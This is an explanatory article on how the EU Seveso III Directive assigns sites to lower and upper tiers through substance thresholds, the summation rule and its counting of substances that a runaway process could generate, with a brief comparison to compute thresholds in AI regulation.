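# How the Seveso III Directive counts dangerous substances, including those a runaway process would create, and whether AI rules could count capabilities the same way

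## What does a site's Seveso tier decide?

The Seveso III Directive (Directive 2012/18/EU) is the law through which EU countries try to prevent major accidents at sites that hold dangerous substances, and to limit the harm from those that still happen. It is named after Seveso, a town north of Milan that a cloud of dioxin reached on 10 July 1976 after a runaway reaction at a nearby chemical plant. The European Community adopted the first directive in 1982 (Magenta, 2026, *Seveso, 50 years on*). A second replaced it in 1996, and the third has applied since 1 June 2015. The opening recitals of the current directive list the accidents at Seveso, Bhopal, Schweizerhalle, Enschede, Toulouse and Buncefield as reasons for the law. The last five happened at a pesticide plant, a chemical warehouse, a fireworks depot, a fertiliser factory and a fuel depot, so the law had to fit businesses with little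 in common except the dangerous substances they kept.

A directive binds governments, and each Member State must write its rules into national law before they bind companies. This is why many of the articles begin with what Member States must require of the operator.

### Establishment, operator, authority

The Directive regulates establishments, each of which is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. An establishment may contain many installations, which are technical units such as a reactor hall or a tank farm with its pipework and private railway siding. The Directive counts quantities across the whole establishment, so an operator with six half-full tanks cannot treat each tank as a separate small site. The operator is the person or company that runs or controls the establishment, and national law may also give that role to whoever has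 the decisive say over its technical operation. The competent authority is the national body that receives the operator's documents and inspects the site. A country may appoint several, as long as they coordinate.

Whatever the quantities involved, the Directive does not apply to military sites, to hazards from ionising radiation, to pipelines and most transport outside an establishment, to the extraction of minerals or offshore oil and gas, or to landfill. Some of these exclusions have exceptions. For example, the Directive does cover onshore underground gas storage and tailings ponds that contain dangerous substances.

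For everything else, the tier depends on which dangerous substances are present and how much of each. Annex I to the Directive lists some by name and covers the rest through hazard categories such as "acute toxic" or "flammable gases". Raw materials, by-products, residues and intermediates all count. Each entry has two qualifying quantities in tonnes. A site below the first is outside the Directive, a site that reaches the first but not the second is lower tier, and a site that reaches the second is upper tier. For chlorine the figures are 10 and 25 tonnes. A site with smaller amounts of several substances can still be covered, because Annex I has a rule for adding them up. A waterworks with 9 tonnes of chlorine and no significant amounts of other dangerous substances has no duties under the Directive, though ordinary workplace safety law still applies.

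### What each tier owes

| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Take all necessary measures against major accidents and prove it on demand (Article 5) | Yes | Yes |
| Notification (Article 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Major-accident prevention policy (Article 8) | Yes, with a review at least every 5 years | Yes, with a review at least every 5 years |
| Safety management system (Article 8, Annex III) | Yes, or other appropriate means | Yes |
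| Safety report (Article 10) | No | Yes, with a review at least every 5 years |
| Emergency plans (Article 12) | No | Internal plan from the operator, external plan from the authorities, tests at least every 3 years |
| Public information (Article 14, Annex V) | Basic facts, permanently available | The same, plus accident scenarios, and safety instructions to neighbours at least every 5 years |
| Inspection (Article 20) | Site visit at least every 36 months, unless an appraisal-based programme applies | Site visit at least every 12 months, unless an appraisal-based programme applies |

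In the notification, the operator tells the authority who runs the site, which substances it holds or is likely to hold, how much of each and in what physical form, what the site does, and what lies around it that could set off an accident or make one worse. The prevention policy sets out in writing the operator's aims, management's responsibilities and a commitment to keep improving. The safety management system puts the policy into practice, and Annex III lists what belongs in it: training, operating procedures, control of changes to the plant, emergency planning, performance monitoring and audits.

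The tiers differ mainly in the safety report, which only upper-tier operators must produce. The report has to demonstrate that the operator has identified the major-accident hazards and possible scenarios and taken the measures needed to prevent them. The minimum contents, set by Annex II, include an inventory with the maximum quantity of each substance, a description of each scenario with its probability or the conditions under which it occurs, an assessment of how far the consequences would reach, and a review of past accidents with the same substances and processes. A lower-tier operator must also prevent accidents and prove on request that it has done so, but it does not have to set out the whole argument in advance.

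The operator of a new upper-tier establishment must send its safety report a reasonable time before construction or operation starts, and the authority must either respond with its conclusions before the start or prohibit the site from opening. The same rules apply before an expansion that would move a lower-tier site into the upper tier. If a site changes tier for another reason, the operator has one year to submit the notification and prepare the major-accident prevention policy, and two years to complete the safety report and internal emergency plan.

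The operator writes the internal emergency plan, which covers measures inside the site, after consulting the staff. The public authorities write the external plan, which covers measures outside it, within two years of receiving the operator's information. They can decide, with reasons, that a site needs no external plan.

Some obligations apply to both tiers. The authority must identify groups of sites, of either tier, that are close enough for an accident at one to spread to another, and the operators must then exchange information. Planners must consider sites of both tiers when they decide what may be built nearby. The ultimate sanction is also the same for both. Member States must prohibit the use of any site whose safety measures are seriously deficient, and may do so if the operator has not submitted its documents on time.

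### How many sites, and how many accidents

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2022, 11,059 establishments in the 27 Member States fell under the Directive in 2022, up from 10,836 in the same countries in 2018. Roughly 4,750 (43%) were upper tier and 6,300 (57%) were lower tier. Germany had 34% of all establishments, France 11%, Italy 9% and Spain 8%. The largest category of activity was power generation, supply and distribution, at 15%, followed by fuel storage at 11% and wholesale and retail at 9%. Italy had 972 sites on 30 June 2026, according to *Establishments with a risk of major accident (provincial and regional distribution)* by ISPRA, the national environmental institute.

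Authorities carry out the duties unevenly. In 2019–2022 they inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous period, and covered the rest through programmes based on an appraisal of each site's hazards. The share of lower-tier sites visited at least every three years rose from 65% to 86%. Authorities had an external emergency plan in place, or had waived it, for 96% of upper-tier sites. But in 2022, 21% of the plans had gone more than three years without a test, longer than the Directive allows. Governments mostly attributed this to the pandemic, though some also cited a lack of staff or money. Over the four years, nine countries shut down operations at a total of 67 sites, 0.6% of all sites.

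Member States must report an accident to the Commission if it meets any one of the criteria in Annex VI. These include one death, six people in hospital for at least a day, €2 million of damage on the site, or a fire, explosion or leak involving at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity of a substance, which for chlorine is 1.25 tonnes. For 2019–2022 the EU database holds 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one event of another kind. That is 15 or 16 major accidents a year, or about one a year for every 700 sites. When the Commission announced the report, it gave an average of just under 22 a year, which is correct only if near misses are counted too. The figure of 62 is probably a little low, because reports typically reach the database between six months and two years after the event, and accidents still under investigation do not appear in it. In January 2026 the European Environment Agency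 took over this database and the one that lists the sites, according to its *About the Industrial Safety site*.

These numbers are weak evidence for the Commission's conclusion that the Directive keeps major accidents rare, because nobody knows how many accidents the same 11,000 sites would have had without the law. The review that preceded the 2012 text found only that the accident rate under the earlier directive had stayed stable. The split between the tiers is a bit more informative. Most of the accidents published so far happened at upper-tier sites, which are the minority. This would be expected if the line between the tiers is in roughly the right place, but a site with a bigger inventory also meets the 5% criterion more easily.

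### Why a well-run site stays in its tier

The Directive defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a dangerous substance or physical situation that could cause damage, and a risk as the likelihood that a specific effect will occur within a given period or in given circumstances. A site's tier depends on the hazard. Under Note 3 to Annex I, operators must use the maximum quantity that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time, rather than the average or the amount a competent operator would lose. A well-maintained upper-tier refinery therefore stays in that tier even after twenty years without an accident, while a careless workshop whose stock stays under the thresholds remains outside the Directive. In practice, an operator can leave the upper tier only by holding less.

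How well the operator runs the site matters only after the tier is set. An authority that schedules visits by appraisal, instead of at the fixed 12- and 36-month intervals, must weigh each site's compliance record along with the harm it could do. Poor management can also lead to an extra inspection within six months, or a ban. Quantity comes first because anyone can work it out from an inventory, or from the plans for an unbuilt plant. The quality of management shows up in inspections and safety reports, which are duties that depend on the tier. If the tier depended on management, authorities would need inspection results before they could decide which sites to inspect.

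The tiers are somewhat blunt, because two sites with the same 25 tonnes of chlorine have the same duties even if one is far more likely to have a leak. Under Article 4, the Commission can propose removing a substance from the Directive if the substance cannot in practice cause a major accident, for instance because of its physical form. An individual site cannot get a similar exemption for being careful.

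The Directive counts dangerous substances that are on the site or due to arrive there. Article 3(12), which defines their "presence", also includes substances that a process, including storage, could foreseeably generate if the operator lost control of it, provided the amount would reach a qualifying quantity. A factory that has never bought, sold or stored a particular toxic gas can therefore have to produce a safety report because of it. The plant near Seveso made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of herbicides, and the dioxin came from a runaway reaction.

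Some AI laws, and several developers' own safety policies, also attach duties to thresholds. A developer produces a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under the EU's AI Act, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, a law firm's series on the Act, a provider must notify the Commission once a model's training compute passes a set figure. Compute is like tonnage in that a developer can estimate it before the run begins. But the danger comes from the model's capabilities, the things it can do, such as write working software or find a security hole in it. A developer knows these for certain only after the model has been trained and tested. In that respect they resemble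 the substances that Article 3(12) adds to the count, which are absent when the process starts and which the operator may or may not be able to foresee.

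## How do the thresholds and the summation rule fix the tier?

An operator works out a site's tier from its inventory, the hazard classification of each substance in it, and Annex I to the Directive. Part 1 of the annex sets qualifying quantities for 21 hazard categories, and Part 2 sets them for 48 named substances or groups of substances. The operator finds the entries that apply to each substance, establishes how much of it counts, and compares that amount with the two thresholds. If no single substance determines the tier, the operator divides each quantity by its threshold and adds up the results.

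### Finding the entry

A substance's hazard classification comes from a separate EU law, the CLP Regulation on the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals. An operator can normally find it on the supplier's safety data sheet. Part 1 of Seveso III's Annex I groups the hazard classes that matter in a sudden accident into four sections.

Section H covers health hazards. H1 holds the most acutely toxic substances (Category 1 in the CLP Regulation). H2 holds Category 2, plus the Category 3 substances that are toxic when inhaled. H3 holds substances that can damage a particular organ after a single exposure. Section P, with 13 entries, covers physical hazards such as explosives, flammable gases and liquids, oxidisers, and substances that catch fire on contact with air. Section E has two entries for substances that poison aquatic life. Section O has three entries for substances that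 react violently or give off flammable or toxic gas on contact with water.

Substances that do harm only over years of exposure mostly fall outside all four sections. For example, removing asbestos board from old railway carriages does not bring a yard under the Directive, according to the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018). The Commission's staff and its expert group on the Directive agreed the interpretations in this document. These interpretations are not the Commission's official position, and only the European Court of Justice can give a final ruling on what the Directive means.

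A mixture counts like the pure substance as long as it keeps the same classification, so the operator enters its full weight. Methanol solutions are harder to count because methanol is both toxic and flammable, and the two classifications have different concentration limits. Waste often has no classification, so under Note 5 to the annex the operator provisionally assigns it to the most similar category or named substance. The same rule applies to contaminated soil that a site stores or treats, but contaminated soil still in the ground does not bring a site under the Directive.

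The thresholds run from one kilogram to 50,000 tonnes:

| Entry in Annex I | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene (named) | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Hydrogen (named) | 5 | 50 |
| Chlorine (named) | 10 | 25 |
| Petroleum products and alternative fuels (named) | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Dioxins and the related furans (named) | none | 0.001 |
| H1, acutely toxic, Category 1 | 5 | 20 |
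| H2, acutely toxic, Category 2 and some of Category 3 | 50 | 200 |
| E1, very toxic to aquatic life | 100 | 200 |
| P5c, flammable liquids in ordinary conditions | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The one-kilogram threshold for dioxins applies to a weighted total, in which the mass of each compound is multiplied by a factor for its toxicity relative to TCDD, the dioxin released at Seveso. The weakest compounds have a factor of 0.0003, so about 3.3 tonnes of one of them would reach the threshold.

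Dioxins are one of six named entries with no lower-tier threshold. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, is another, with an upper-tier threshold of 150 kilograms. The Seveso Expert Group interprets the rules for these entries to mean that no duties apply below the upper-tier threshold, and that the notification and the safety report are both due once a site reaches it.

If a substance has its own entry in Part 2, the thresholds there replace those of its category, whether they are stricter or more lenient. Chlorine's entry sets thresholds of 10 and 25 tonnes, instead of the 50 and 200 it would have under H2. Methanol is also toxic enough for H2, but its entry sets 500 and 5,000 tonnes. The named thresholds still apply when the operator stores the substance in a more dangerous state. The Seveso Expert Group reached this conclusion for a named gas kept as a liquid above its boiling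 point, even though the thresholds for flammable liquids in that condition are stricter. Note 21 makes an exception for seven named entries, among them methyl acrylate. If one of these substances also meets the definition of a flammable liquid under hazardous conditions, the lowest of the possible thresholds applies.

Some named entries cover a group of substances, and the operator compares the group's total quantity with the thresholds. Entry 33 lists 17 carcinogens or families of carcinogens, with a lower-tier threshold of 0.5 tonnes and an upper-tier threshold of 2 tonnes. A site with 1.5 tonnes of one and 1 tonne of another has 2.5 tonnes in total, so it is upper tier.

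Many substances not named in Part 2 belong to several categories. White phosphorus catches fire in air (P7), is acutely toxic (H2) and poisons aquatic life (E1). Under Note 6, the lowest applicable threshold counts. The lower-tier threshold for white phosphorus is therefore 50 tonnes, the figure for both P7 and H2, rather than the 100 tonnes for E1.

For flammable liquids, the entry also depends on how the operator handles them. A liquid of flammability Category 2 or 3 has thresholds of 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes at ordinary temperature and pressure, but 10 and 50 tonnes above its boiling point. The Seveso Expert Group considered a site that stores 5,000 tonnes of o-xylene, a solvent, at ambient temperature, keeps another 10 tonnes hot and under pressure, and uses 5 tonnes above the boiling point. If the strictest thresholds applied to all 5,015 tonnes, the site would hold about 100 times the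 upper-tier threshold. The group instead treated the three portions as if they were different substances, each with its own threshold, so the 5,000 tonnes just reach the lower tier and fall far short of the upper one. If the conditions fluctuate, the group advises operators to assume the worst case.

### Working out the quantity

The maximum quantity on site at any one time decides the tier, with no grace period for short peaks. A site that exceeds a threshold for a few weeks a year comes under the Directive for those weeks. The Seveso Expert Group suggests that operators who briefly drop below a threshold may prefer to keep complying, to avoid resubmitting their notifications and safety reports. Depending on national practice, the maximum can be the quantity the operator expects, the capacity of the tanks, or the amount in the permit, so identical plants in different countries could be counted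 differently.

The answers also cover substances in transit. In one example, a warehouse operator holds 20 tonnes of H1 substances and claims that 16 of them are in transit, which would leave 4 tonnes, below the lower-tier threshold of 5. The group rejected the claim because the warehouse exists to store dangerous substances and 20 tonnes are there continuously. The upper-tier threshold for H1 is 20 tonnes, so the warehouse falls in the upper tier. Kerosene in an airport's storage tanks and pipes counts towards the airport's total, but fuel in the tanks of parked aircraft does not, since each aircraft is there only for a limited time.

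Under Note 3, operators ignore a substance present in quantities of no more than 2% of the relevant threshold, as long as its location means that it cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For the lower tier, 2% is 200 kilograms of chlorine, or one tonne of a liquefied flammable gas such as propane, which has a threshold of 50 tonnes. An operator could leave out a one-tonne propane tank at the far end of a field, but would have to count the same tank if it stood against the wall of a chlorine store, where a fire could burst the chlorine cylinders.

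The 2% limit applies to the quantity in a particular place. The Seveso Expert Group confirmed that an operator can leave out an isolated store even if the site holds far more of the same substance elsewhere. Neither the note nor the group's answer limits how many stores an operator can leave out. Read literally, the note would let an operator leave out fifty isolated stores of 200 kilograms of chlorine, although together they hold the 10 tonnes that trigger the lower tier. If a substance has two classifications, the same quantity can also be below 2% of one threshold and above 2% of the other. For example, 1.5 tonnes of a substance in both H2 and E1 is 3% of the H2 threshold and 1.5% of the E1 threshold, so it counts towards the health total but not the environmental one.

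The exemption affects only the tier. At an upper-tier site, the safety report should still mention the small stores and explain why they do not present a major-accident hazard.

### Where the thresholds came from

The first Seveso directive of 1982 relied mainly on a list of 180 named substances. The 1996 directive used categories for most cases and a named list for the exceptions. Wood (2009) reviewed this approach for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria*. A list leaves no doubt about what is on it, but governments have to keep it up to date and argue over each addition. A category also covers dangerous chemicals that have never caused an accident, and takes in new ones as soon as they receive the classification. When Wood was writing, Europe was the only region known to use categories rather than lists to select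 sites with toxic substances.

In 1985 V. C. Marshall of the University of Bradford, under contract to the Commission, defined a threshold as the mass at which a substance has the potential to cause a major accident. He added that no single figure could express that potential. His method combined records of past accidents with measures of how severe the hazard was. According to Wood, most of the thresholds for flammables and explosives are more or less based on his recommendations.

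The method did not work well for toxic substances. In a second contractor's report, from 1989, G. Bello and colleagues explained that the critical mass of a toxic gas can only be found by simulating how it disperses, which depends on the gas's density and viscosity, the local weather, the roughness of the ground and any obstacles. A single tonnage for a whole category cannot reflect all these factors. Wood found no clear explanation for the figures that legislators eventually chose for the toxic categories. She thought it plausible that experts had cautiously estimated an average minimum quantity for a number of important substances, perhaps considering past accidents or the smallest common container. The 50-tonne threshold for H2, which matters in a large share of tier calculations, therefore has weaker support than the 10-tonne threshold for flammable gases.

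Wood lists why each named substance's thresholds differ from those of its category, and danger is only one of the reasons. Chlorine has low thresholds because it is widely used and has a bad accident record. Hydrogen's lower-tier threshold is 5 tonnes instead of the 10 for flammable gases, also because of its accident history, and methyl isocyanate's 150 kilograms replaced 5 and 20 tonnes because of Bhopal. But the reason listed for ethylene oxide and propylene oxide is "political", and the reason for methanol is "pragmatic". Petroleum products have high thresholds partly because lower ones would have turned petrol stations into major-hazard sites. For liquefied petroleum gas, the Commission proposed 50 and 200 tonnes instead of 10 and 50 to avoid covering too many sites. Raising the thresholds for that gas alone would have put users of other liquefied gases at a competitive disadvantage,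 so the final entry gave all of them the higher figures.

Wood calls the category thresholds "highly imperfect proxies for hazard potential". She uses pentane, a common industrial liquid, to show how arbitrary the cut-offs can be. Some tests put its boiling point at 35 °C and others at 36 °C. A liquid that boiled at up to 35 °C was "extremely flammable" and reached the upper tier at 50 tonnes, while one that boiled just above 35 °C was "highly flammable" and did not reach even the lower tier until 5,000 tonnes. She thinks such cut-offs are sometimes unfair but still necessary, because the alternative is an endless list of exceptions. She also reports that hardly anyone had challenged the category thresholds, except for a few substances. This may be due as much to a lack of better data as to the quality of the figures.

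Accidents have prompted some of the corrections. After the fireworks explosion at Enschede in 2000 and the ammonium nitrate explosion at Toulouse in 2001, a 2003 amendment redefined the explosives categories and split ammonium nitrate into four entries instead of two. The lower-tier threshold for ammonium nitrate now depends on its composition and purity, ranging from 5,000 tonnes for compound fertilisers that can sustain their own decomposition to 10 tonnes for material that fails its specifications.

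Changes in how substances are classified can also change which sites the directive covers. Wood describes a worry among some in industry that reclassifying chromium trioxide from "toxic" to "very toxic" would bring in many electroplating workshops that posed no major hazard. Even if they were right, the directive gave nobody the power to adjust the coverage of a single substance without new legislation. When the EU later replaced its old classes with those of the CLP Regulation, the two sets did not match for toxic substances. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) aligned "very toxic" with Category 1 and "toxic" with Category 2 and part of Category 3. It also gave ammonia, boron trifluoride and hydrogen sulphide their own named entries to keep their thresholds unchanged.

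In the same proposal, the European Commission asked for the power to correct Annex I itself, through delegated acts, when a reclassification brought in substances that posed no major hazard or left out some that did. Under Article 4 of the adopted text, the Commission can only propose a substance's removal. Member States may set stricter rules than the Directive's but not looser ones.

The thresholds in use today appear to be those of 2012. The UK's official archive holds Annex I as it stood in the European Union on 31 December 2020, and no later amendment has come to light. The negotiating mandate in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which national governments agreed in June 2026 to cut administrative burdens, would amend the directives on waste, industrial emissions and medium-sized combustion plants, but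 not the Seveso Directive. In its 2025 report on the Directive, the European Commission described hydrogen and battery safety as critical concerns, but it offered an exchange of knowledge between authorities and experts, with no new thresholds. In July 2026 it promised to keep the framework "fit for purpose", according to The Brussels Times' *Seveso disaster’s legacy persists as EU vows tougher safety rules* (2026). So a hydrogen store still enters the lower tier at 5 tonnes, a tenth of the threshold for natural gas.

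### Adding the fractions

Without a rule for adding, an operator could keep 9 tonnes of chlorine, 45 tonnes of H2 substances and 4 tonnes of H1 substances on one site, each just below its threshold, and owe nothing. Note 4 closes this gap. For each substance or category, the operator divides the quantity on site (q) by the qualifying quantity (Q) and adds the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

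If the sum is 1 or more with the lower-tier figures as Q, the site is at least lower tier. If it is 1 or more with the upper-tier figures, the site is upper tier. The operator does this three times, for three kinds of danger:

- The health sum takes in everything in section H, plus the named substances that have an acute toxicity or single-exposure organ classification.
- The physical sum takes in everything in section P, plus the named substances that are explosive, flammable, oxidising or otherwise physically dangerous.
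- The environmental sum takes in everything in section E, plus the named substances that are dangerous to aquatic life.

A site meets the test for a tier if any one of the three sums is 1 or more. A substance with several classifications goes into each sum it belongs to, at its lowest threshold within that hazard group. White phosphorus counts in all three, so 40 tonnes of it adds 0.8 to the health sum, 0.8 to the physical sum and 0.4 to the environmental sum in the lower-tier test.

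Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine, 15 tonnes of unnamed H2 substances and 40 tonnes of unnamed E1 substances, and the unnamed substances have no other relevant classification. None of these quantities reaches its own threshold. Chlorine counts towards all three sums because it is toxic, dangerous to aquatic life and an oxidising gas.

| Sum | Lower-tier test | Upper-tier test |
|---|---|---|
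| Health | 6/10 + 15/50 = 0.9 | 6/25 + 15/200 = 0.315 |
| Physical | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/25 = 0.24 |
| Environmental | 6/10 + 40/100 = 1.0 | 6/25 + 40/200 = 0.44 |

The environmental sum is exactly 1, which makes the site lower tier. If the operator removed one tonne of the E1 substances, the sum would fall to 0.99 and the site would no longer fall under the Directive. The E1 stock would have to grow to 152 tonnes before the site became upper tier.

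Chlorine counts here against its own thresholds of 10 and 25 tonnes, even though the health sum also includes H2 substances, whose thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes. The Seveso Expert Group considered this same combination of chlorine, H2 and E1 substances and concluded that operators should divide the chlorine by its own threshold, rather than pool it with the other substances and divide by the category's. The choice decides the tier in this example, because pooling would give 21/50 = 0.42 for health and 46/100 = 0.46 for the environment, and the site would have no duties under the Directive.

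The rule also adds named substances together. A company with 4 tonnes each of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide is below the lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes for each, but the sum is 4/5 + 4/5 = 1.6, which is above 1. The o-xylene site from the earlier example reaches the lower tier through its 5,000 tonnes at ambient temperature. Its upper-tier sum is 5,000/50,000 + 10/200 + 5/50 = 0.25, so it stays in the lower tier.

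A site can also be lower tier when its substances are counted individually but upper tier when they are added together. With 12 tonnes of chlorine and 105 tonnes of H2 substances, both quantities exceed their lower-tier thresholds, but each is only about half its upper-tier threshold. The upper-tier health sum is 12/25 + 105/200 = 1.005, which exceeds 1, so the site is upper tier and the operator has to produce a safety report.

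Section O substances are not included in any of the three sums. A warehouse could hold 90 tonnes of sodium, which reacts violently with water and has a threshold of 100 tonnes, and 45 tonnes of a substance that gives off toxic gas when wet and has a threshold of 50 tonnes. The two fractions would total 1.8, but because they are not added, the warehouse stays outside the Directive unless the substances have another classification. The annex does not explain this omission. Named substances listed only as carcinogens are also left out of the sums and count only against their own thresholds. Note 4 has no special provision for substances that would form only if a process went out of control.

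### What the sum assumes

The summation rule treats equal fractions of a threshold as equally dangerous, so six tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of an H2 substance each add 0.6 to the health sum. Marshall's definition gives this some support. If a threshold is the mass at which a substance becomes capable of causing a major accident, then 0.6 means much the same for any substance. But not all thresholds follow that definition. Where legislators raised a threshold to spare an industry or lowered one for political reasons, the fraction reflects that decision as well as the danger. For example, 100 tonnes of methanol adds 0.2 to the health sum under its own threshold of 500 tonnes. Under the H2 threshold, which would otherwise apply because of its toxicity, the same amount would add 2.

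The two columns of Annex I also weight substances differently against each other. One tonne of chlorine counts as much as 5 tonnes of an H2 substance in the lower-tier sum (50/10) and 8 tonnes in the upper-tier sum (200/25). For E1 substances, the figure falls from 10 tonnes to 8. These ratios would be the same in both columns if each threshold measured danger and danger rose in proportion to quantity, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

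There are also physical reasons to doubt that hazard is proportional to quantity. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the mass, so doubling the explosive increases the distance by about a quarter. Splitting a 10-tonne store into two separate stores of 5 tonnes makes the worst single accident smaller but creates two places where one can happen. The sum is the same for both arrangements, and apart from the 2% rule it does not reflect where on the site the substances are or whether they could be released together.

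These are reasons to distrust the sum as a measure of risk, but they matter less for its purpose, which is to decide who must write a safety report. A rule based on dispersion models would track danger more closely, but its result would depend on the scenario chosen, so an operator and an authority could assign different tiers to the same inventory.

The gap between the three sums is harder to defend, because dangers of different kinds can combine, as when a gas fire spreads to a toxic store and the firefighting water washes chemicals into a river. A site with 45 tonnes of H2 substances, 9 tonnes of a flammable gas that the Directive does not list by name and 90 tonnes of E1 substances scores 0.9 in each sum, so it is in neither tier, even if the gas tank stands next to the toxic drums.

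## When does a substance that is not on site count as present?

Annex I sets thresholds for dangerous substances that are "present" at an establishment. Article 3(12) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), the legal text of Seveso III, counts a substance as present if it is on the site or if the operator anticipates having it there. The definition's generated-substances clause adds those that could foreseeably form during a loss of control, in quantities that reach a threshold.

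### Substances the operator has or expects

Actual and anticipated presence are fairly easy to establish. BMU's *Vollzugshilfe zur Störfall-Verordnung* (2004) explains both. It is the German federal environment ministry's guidance on the Major Accidents Ordinance, which puts the EU rules into German law. Anticipated presence ("planned" presence in the German text) matters most for plants that can switch between products. The ministry counts any substance that the plant is designed and suited to make or use, even if it does not do so regularly. If the permit limits the quantity, that limit is the planned quantity. A plant with a permit for 12 tonnes of chlorine is therefore lower tier even in a year when it makes something else.

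The ministry called the remaining case "possible" presence, which covers substances that would arise if a process went out of control. German practice still treats this case separately from actual and planned presence. The *Fachtechnische Stellungnahme* (2025), an expert assessment for a planned battery store at Kölsa, covers actual and planned quantities in one section and what a runaway would generate in another.

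British terminology is looser. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, also uses "anticipated presence" for the loss-of-control case in *FAQs by Regulation*, its answers on the regulations that implement Seveso III there. But the two cases need quite different evidence. An operator can find an anticipated quantity in a permit or production plan, whereas a generated quantity depends on which accidents the operator should have foreseen.

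### From listed installations to "the processes"

The 1982 directive applied mainly to listed types of installation in which dangerous substances were, or might be, involved. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), or Seveso II, replaced it and dropped the list, and from then on the law covered any establishment with enough dangerous substances. According to the recitals of Seveso II, a list that names some installations and leaves out others with identical hazards may let potential sources of major accidents escape regulation.

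Seveso II mentioned generated substances in two places, with different wording. Article 2(1), which decided whether the directive applied, covered substances that "it is believed may be generated" if the operator lost control of "an industrial chemical process". Article 3(4), which defined "dangerous substance", included those "which it is reasonable to suppose may be generated in the event of accident". "Accident" covers much more than the failure of a chemical process, so a substance created by a warehouse fire could be a dangerous substance under Article 3(4) without counting towards the thresholds under Article 2(1).

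Governments intended the narrower scope. *Agreed questions and answers*, the guidance that national authorities and the Commission settled under Seveso II, explains that the drafters deliberately chose "industrial chemical process" so that it would be feasible to determine which sites the directive covered (European Commission, *Council Directive 96/82/EC as amended by Council Directive 2003/105/EC*, 2008). Substances formed in a warehouse fire did not count, nor did the storage of harmless materials that could turn into dangerous ones in an accident.

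The German ministry had reached the same result in 2004. It limited possible presence to plants that need a pollution-control permit and convert substances chemically. It applied the wider wording of Article 3(4) to sites that were already covered, whose operators had to take account of dangerous substances that could reasonably be expected to form in any malfunction. A chemical warehouse covered because of its stock therefore had to plan for toxic smoke, but the smoke could not bring an otherwise exempt warehouse under the rules.

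Seveso III replaced both passages with a single one:

| | Seveso II, Article 2(1) | Seveso II, Article 3(4) | Seveso III, Article 3(12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it decided | Whether the directive applied | What was a dangerous substance | Which substances are present |
| Standard | "it is believed" | "reasonable to suppose" | "reasonable to foresee" |
| Event | Loss of control of an industrial chemical process | Any accident | Loss of control of the processes, including storage |
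| Minimum quantity | A threshold in Annex I | None | A threshold in Annex I |

The change from "an industrial chemical process" to "the processes, including storage activities" widened the clause most. A logistics company that only stores goods now has to consider what they could turn into, as chemical manufacturers did under Seveso II. Seveso III removed a limit chosen to keep the earlier directive's scope workable, and most of the later disputes are about what should replace it.

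Seveso II did not settle whose belief mattered. Under the new standard, "reasonable to foresee", an operator who has never thought about a dangerous side reaction cannot rely on that ignorance if a competent operator would have thought of it. The new standard also excludes possibilities that only an unusually anxious inspector believes in.

The definition of "dangerous substance" no longer refers to accidents, but this probably narrows it very little. Article 3(10) now refers to substances that Annex I covers, without requiring them to be on site beforehand, so chlorine that forms in an accident still meets the definition. A major accident at a site that the Directive already covers can therefore involve a generated gas, even if the amount is below the threshold.

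### Germany's test of foreseeability

The Directive does not define "reasonable to foresee", "process" or "loss of control". The most detailed answer comes from KAS-43, the German Commission for Plant Safety's guidance on working out the quantities an uncontrolled process would generate. The Commission is an expert body that advises the federal government.

KAS-43 takes "reasonable to foresee" to mean "cannot reasonably be excluded". Read literally, the Directive seems to require some positive reason to expect that a substance could form. Under the German reading, the operator must count the substance unless there is a reason to conclude that it will not form. An operator who has never studied a reaction has no basis for excluding a runaway, so a lack of data cannot keep the site out of scope. But an analyst can rarely exclude anything completely, so the German reading is workable only if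 it also specifies how much protection is enough.

KAS-43 allows an operator to conclude that generation of a dangerous substance is not foreseeable if there are at least two independent engineered safeguards against it, or one that is inherently safe. Organisational measures, such as operating instructions, staff training or a second person checking a valve, do not count.

An engineered safeguard could be a device that shuts off the feed to a reactor when the temperature rises too far, and a second could be an emergency cooling system with its own power supply. They are independent only if no single fault disables both. Suppose each safeguard fails one time in a hundred when it is needed. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together about one time in ten thousand. If both rely on the same thermometer, and a faulty thermometer usually causes their failures, the pair fails almost as often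 as one safeguard alone. An inherently safe design makes the dangerous reaction impossible instead of interrupting it, for example by heating a vessel with water that can never get hot enough to start the reaction.

Excluding organisational measures fits the accident record. According to the recitals of Seveso II, most of the major accidents reported in the Community resulted from managerial or organisational shortcomings. When management fails, its instructions are likely to fail too. The distinction between physical and organisational measures is less clear in practice, because a shut-off valve works only if somebody tests and repairs it, which also depends on management.

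The commission also lists types of plant where the question of generated substances always matters. The list is not exhaustive, so operators of other plants still have to consider what could form. Operators and inspectors can use it as a starting point, whereas the 1982 lists set the limits of the law.

### Acids and alkalis in storage

KAS-43 uses the storage of acids and alkalis as an example. Two common products, hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite solution (an alkaline bleach), give off chlorine when mixed. They can mix if a tanker driver connects a hose to the wrong tank.

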